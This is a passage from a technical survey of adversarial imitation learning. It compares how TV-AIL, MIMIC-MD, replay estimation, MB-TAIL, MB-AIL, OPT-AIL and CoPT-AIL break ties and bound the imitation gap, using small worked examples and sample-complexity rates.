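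Outside RBAS problems, a terminal loss can do harm. Suppose the two-state problem has only one step, and four of ten demonstrations start in L. Any probability of staying in L from 0.8 to 1 is then optimal, and this range includes the expert's policy. With a terminal loss, the learner must also match the states after that step, which makes 0.8 the only optimum and rules out the expert's policy.

The second repair replaces the policy at the last step, H, with BC's. By the rule for one state, copying the observed frequencies is always optimal at that step, and every action is optimal in a state without data. The new policy therefore still minimises the TV objective exactly on any problem, so this repair only breaks ties between optimal policies.

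On an RBAS problem, the learner reaches step H with the expert's state distribution. It then loses reward only in states that no demonstration visits at that step. A state with probability p contributes at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected loss, which never exceeds 1/(eN). With G good states, the expected gap is therefore at most min(1, G/(eN)). This matches the order min(1, |S|/N) that Xu and colleagues give, which is better than BC's bound for every N.

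With 19 equally likely good states, two actions and 100 demonstrations, the override gives an expected gap of about 0.002. Without it, the expected gap could reach 0.17 if the learner broke ties in the worst way. With one demonstration, the override gives an expected gap of 9/19, or about 0.47. In the 1,000-step test where TV-AIL's gap was 0.71, Xu and colleagues measured gaps of 0.58 for the method of Abbeel and Ng, 0.81 for the method of Syed and Schapire, and 0.95 for GAIL, which is the largest possible loss from ties.

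### Fixing the action where the data show it

At earlier steps, TV-AIL may drop an action that every demonstration shows. Rajaraman and colleagues rule this out with a constraint. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, assumes a deterministic expert and known transitions. It has five steps:

1. Split the N demonstrations at random into two halves, D1 and D2.
2. Wherever D1 visits a state at a given step, fix the policy there to the demonstrated action.
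3. Say that an episode has "left D1" once it has been in a state that D1 does not visit at that step. It keeps this label until it ends.
4. For each step and state–action pair, find the fraction of D2 that is at the pair and has left D1.
5. Among the policies that step 2 allows, choose the one whose own probabilities of being at each pair after leaving D1 are closest to these fractions, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

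Until an episode leaves D1, every allowed policy acts exactly as the expert does. The learner can therefore calculate the expert's probability of reaching any state-action pair without leaving D1, and only has to estimate the probability of reaching it after leaving D1. That estimate comes from D2, because the demonstrations in D1 never leave D1. Adding the D2 fractions to the calculated probabilities gives an estimate of the expert's whole occupancy, which is more accurate than the raw counts because only the D2 part contains sampling noise.

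The rate follows from how small that part is. The expert leaves D1 with probability of order |S|H/N. If a total probability p is spread over |S| pairs, estimating it from about N samples gives a summed error of order √(|S|p/N). With p = |S|H/N, this is |S|√H/N at each step, or |S|H^(3/2)/N over the episode. Plain matching has p = 1, which gives H√(|S|/N). Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the expected gap of MIMIC-MD is at most of order

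min(H, H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N)

The last term is smaller than BC's |S|H²/N by a factor of √H. They also conjectured that plain matching cannot reach this rate, because it may depart from observed actions. Swamy and colleagues later confirmed this with a lower bound.

In the two-state problem with four demonstrations starting in L and six in R, MIMIC-MD puts five of the ten in D1. D1 shows "stay" in both states unless all five start in R, which has a 2.4% chance of happening. If D1 shows both, the constraint makes the whole policy match the expert's. Otherwise, four of the five demonstrations in D2 start in L, which is more than the learner's probability of 0.5, so matching leads the learner to stay in L too. In the problem with the state Start, where TV-AIL can give the demonstrated action zero probability, any demonstration in D1 fixes the action's probability at 1.

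Ties can remain in states that do not appear in D1. Suppose only one of the ten demonstrations starts in L, and the split puts it in D2. The learner may then cross out of L at step 1 with any probability up to 0.6, even though the right action is in D2. Also requiring the learner to copy the actions in D2 would remove this tie. The guarantee would still hold, because its proof only requires that the expert's policy remain a candidate.

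Rajaraman and colleagues warn that the minimisation may be hard because the probabilities in it are polynomials of degree H in the policy. We can avoid this by adding to each state a flag that records whether the episode has left D1. If the learner may randomise where D1 has no data, we can then write the objective and constraints in terms of the occupancies of the flagged states and find an exact optimum with a linear program. Xu and colleagues (2022) note that a linear program also solves plain TV-AIL.

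### Replaying cloned actions

MIMIC-MD needs a table of visited states, which is useless if states rarely repeat. Swamy and colleagues generalise it with replay estimation, which changes the target the policy has to match rather than restricting the policy.

The learner trains BC on D1 and runs the resulting policy many times in a simulator. A membership function gives each state a value between 0 and 1, according to how reliably BC reproduces the expert's action there. At each step, a replayed episode is weighted by the product of these values so far, so one state where BC is unreliable reduces the weight for the rest of the episode. The weight must stay reduced because BC may take a wrong action and still reach a state where it is reliable, but with a different probability from the expert's.

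The new target is the weighted average of the replays plus an average over D2, in which each demonstration has a weight of one minus the same product. In a problem with few states, membership can be 1 in the states that D1 visits and 0 elsewhere. The target is then the sharper estimate from MIMIC-MD, apart from the noise of using a finite number of replays.

In the two-state problem with four starts in L and six in R, suppose D1 includes starts in both states. BC then always stays, and the simulator starts it in L and R equally often. No episode leaves D1, so D2 has no weight. With unlimited replays, the target is 0.5 for each state at both steps, which is the expert's true occupancy. The table compares the TV scores of a policy that always stays and one that crosses out of L with probability 0.2 at step 1, under the old and new targets.

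| Target | L, stay | R, stay | Score of always staying | Score of sometimes crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Replay estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The chance surplus of starts in R has disappeared, and always staying is now the only optimum. A little noise remains because the number of replays is finite. The share of episodes starting in L has a standard deviation of 0.158 in ten demonstrations and 0.016 in 1,000 replays. If L's share in the replays is 0.016 too low, the learner crosses about 3% of the time. More replays reduce this error without new demonstrations.

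Replay estimation also repairs the problem with Start when every demonstration went to L. Half the replays go to L and keep their full weight. The other half go to R, which D1 does not contain, so they lose their weight, and D2 has no episodes there to replace them. From step 2 on, the target is therefore 0.5 for L and 0 for R. If the learner plays the expert's action with probability x, its score is

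2(1 − x) + 0.5(H − 1)

For every H, the only minimum is at x = 1. The target is still wrong about R, but the resulting error is the same for every x.

Without a constraint on the policy, ties can remain even in states that D1 visits. Suppose episodes start in V with probability 0.9 and in U with probability 0.1, and every action leads to a third state, W, where the episode ends after one more action. With probability 0.35, all ten demonstrations start in V. In that case, the replay target for the demonstrated action in W is 0.9, because replays that start in U have no weight. The learner always reaches W, so it may play the demonstrated action there with any probability from 0.9 to 1. MIMIC-MD would fix this probability at 1.

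Swamy and colleagues' guarantee therefore concerns total reward. For a deterministic expert and a finite set of states, with high probability the gap in total reward is of order min(|S|H^(3/2)/N, H√(|S|/N)), up to a logarithmic factor. For large problems, they estimate membership from the disagreement among several BC policies trained from different initial values. This version performed better than plain matching on simulated walking and hopping robots with added noise.

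### Unknown transitions

MIMIC-MD calculates probabilities from the true transitions, and replay estimation needs an accurate simulator. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents MB-TAIL, a three-part algorithm that needs neither if the learner can practise in the environment.

1. The learner explores without any reward and builds a model of the transitions. It continues until the model predicts the expected total reward of every policy to within ε, for every reward function with values between −1 and 1.
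2. It trains BC on D1 and runs the BC policy in the real environment. From these runs it keeps only the steps before the episode leaves D1, and it takes the rest of the estimate from D2.
3. It matches the combined estimate by minimising the TV objective in the learned model.

Part 1 is a reinforcement learning technique called reward-free exploration. A model that predicts all these rewards to within ε also predicts every policy's occupancy to within ε in summed difference, by the same argument that turns TV-AIL into a game. The final gap is at most twice the expert estimate's error, plus twice the model's error, plus the optimisation error.

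The estimate in part 2 need not be a probability distribution. If D1 contains only starts in R and four of the five demonstrations in D2 start in L, the estimate is about 0.5 for R and 0.8 for L, which add up to about 1.3. The usual bounds for estimating a distribution do not apply here, so the proof uses Chernoff bounds.

To bring the gap below ε, MB-TAIL needs on the order of H^(3/2)|S|/ε demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as MIMIC-MD. It also needs on the order of H³|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes, nearly all of them for exploration. Online apprenticeship learning (OAL), the best earlier method for unknown transitions, matches the raw counts from the demonstrations, and it needs on the order of H²|S|/ε² demonstrations and H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes. With 100 demonstrations of the Reset Cliff problem, MB-TAIL had a smaller gap than OAL after the same amount of practice.

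The result assumes a deterministic expert and covers only total reward. The final matching is over all policies, so the tie in W can also occur with MB-TAIL.

### Guarantees over a class of rewards

Recent methods mostly don't use tables of states. The opponent chooses a reward function from a given class, and the learner minimises the largest gap in expected total reward over that class.

Li and colleagues use this objective in their model-based algorithm, MB-AIL. The number of expert demonstrations it needs depends on the variance of the expert's total reward. In each round, the learner runs its current policy once and the opponent updates the reward. The learner then keeps every transition model that fits the observed moves almost as well as the best one, and picks the pair of model and policy with the highest predicted reward. This optimism leads it to explore where the models still disagree.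 After K rounds, it returns one of its K policies at random.

If no episode earns more than 1 in total, the number of practice episodes needed is of order

(1 + σ²·(d·log N_P + log N_R))/ε²

plus terms of order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy and reward considered, N_P and N_R measure the sizes of the model and reward classes, and d measures how hard the transitions are to learn. With 64 demonstrations of a simulated humanoid robot, MB-AIL earned 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885. GAIL earned 1,614 and BC 343.

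The guarantee bounds the gap for every reward in the class but does not cover individual actions. A learner can play an action that the expert never takes, provided this does not substantially lower the return under any reward in the class.

OPT-AIL (2024) pursues the same kind of objective without learning a transition model. It optimises a separate reward for each step and chooses its policy optimistically. According to Li and colleagues, it needs on the order of H²·log N_R/ε² demonstrations when the reward at each step is at most 1, even if the expert's policy is stochastic. Zhou and colleagues list its guarantee as a bound on the ordinary imitation gap, so this guarantee too concerns only total reward.

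### A penalty that breaks ties

In the penalised objective of Zhou and colleagues, the penalty for diverging from a reference policy determines what happens in a tie. In each round, the probability of an action is proportional to

π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference policy, Q is the estimated value of the action and τ is the strength of the penalty. If two actions have the same estimated value, the learner plays them in the same proportion as the reference policy does. If the reference policy never plays an action, neither does the learner.

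Zhou and colleagues mention a BC policy as one possible reference. If the reference is plain BC, the learner never plays an unseen action in a visited state, which is the same protection MIMIC-MD gives. In the two-state problem with four starts in L and six in R, the learner could only stay. This choice is safe if the expert is deterministic. But if the expert acts at random and the sample misses one of its actions, the expert's own policy has an infinite penalty and the guarantee becomes useless.

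For fixed penalties, the guarantee after K practice episodes is of order 1/K + 1/N. It does not directly bound the ordinary imitation gap or the probability of any single action.

### Starting from a cloned policy and a cloned reward

Practitioners often train a policy with BC before adversarial imitation, but this helps little because the policy usually gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the reward, which is still initialized at random. The paper's bound on the gap after K rounds contains a policy error and a reward error, and BC reduces only the policy error.

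Their method, CoPT-AIL, obtains a starting reward from the same BC policy. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that the expert plays every action with positive probability and favours better actions exponentially. If Q and V are the soft values of an action and a state, then

log π^E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where π^E is the expert's policy, r is the true reward and s′ is the next state. Over an episode, the V terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, which no policy can influence. The logarithm of the expert's policy therefore gives the same difference in total reward between any two policies as the true reward does. CoPT-AIL uses the logarithm of the BC policy as an estimate of it. Xu, Chen and colleagues prove a better bound on the imitation gap than for adversarial imitation without pretraining. The bound again concerns total reward.

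Pretraining does not change the objective. The opponent may choose any reward between 0 and 1 for each state–action pair and step. The largest gap it can produce between the policy's expected total reward and the total estimated from the demonstration counts is exactly half the TV objective. CoPT-AIL and TV-AIL therefore have the same exact optima, including the wrong ones, when the transitions are known.

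The starting policy can still limit which of these optima training reaches. In the analysed version with policy pretraining alone, each update multiplies an action's current probability by a positive factor and then rescales, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. A learner that starts from plain BC therefore never crosses out of L in the two-state problem, even though crossing would lower its TV score. The theory does not cover this case. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so a starting policy with zeros makes the policy error infinite. For the bound to be useful, the starting policy must also give every action some probability, and training can then increase the probability of crossing.
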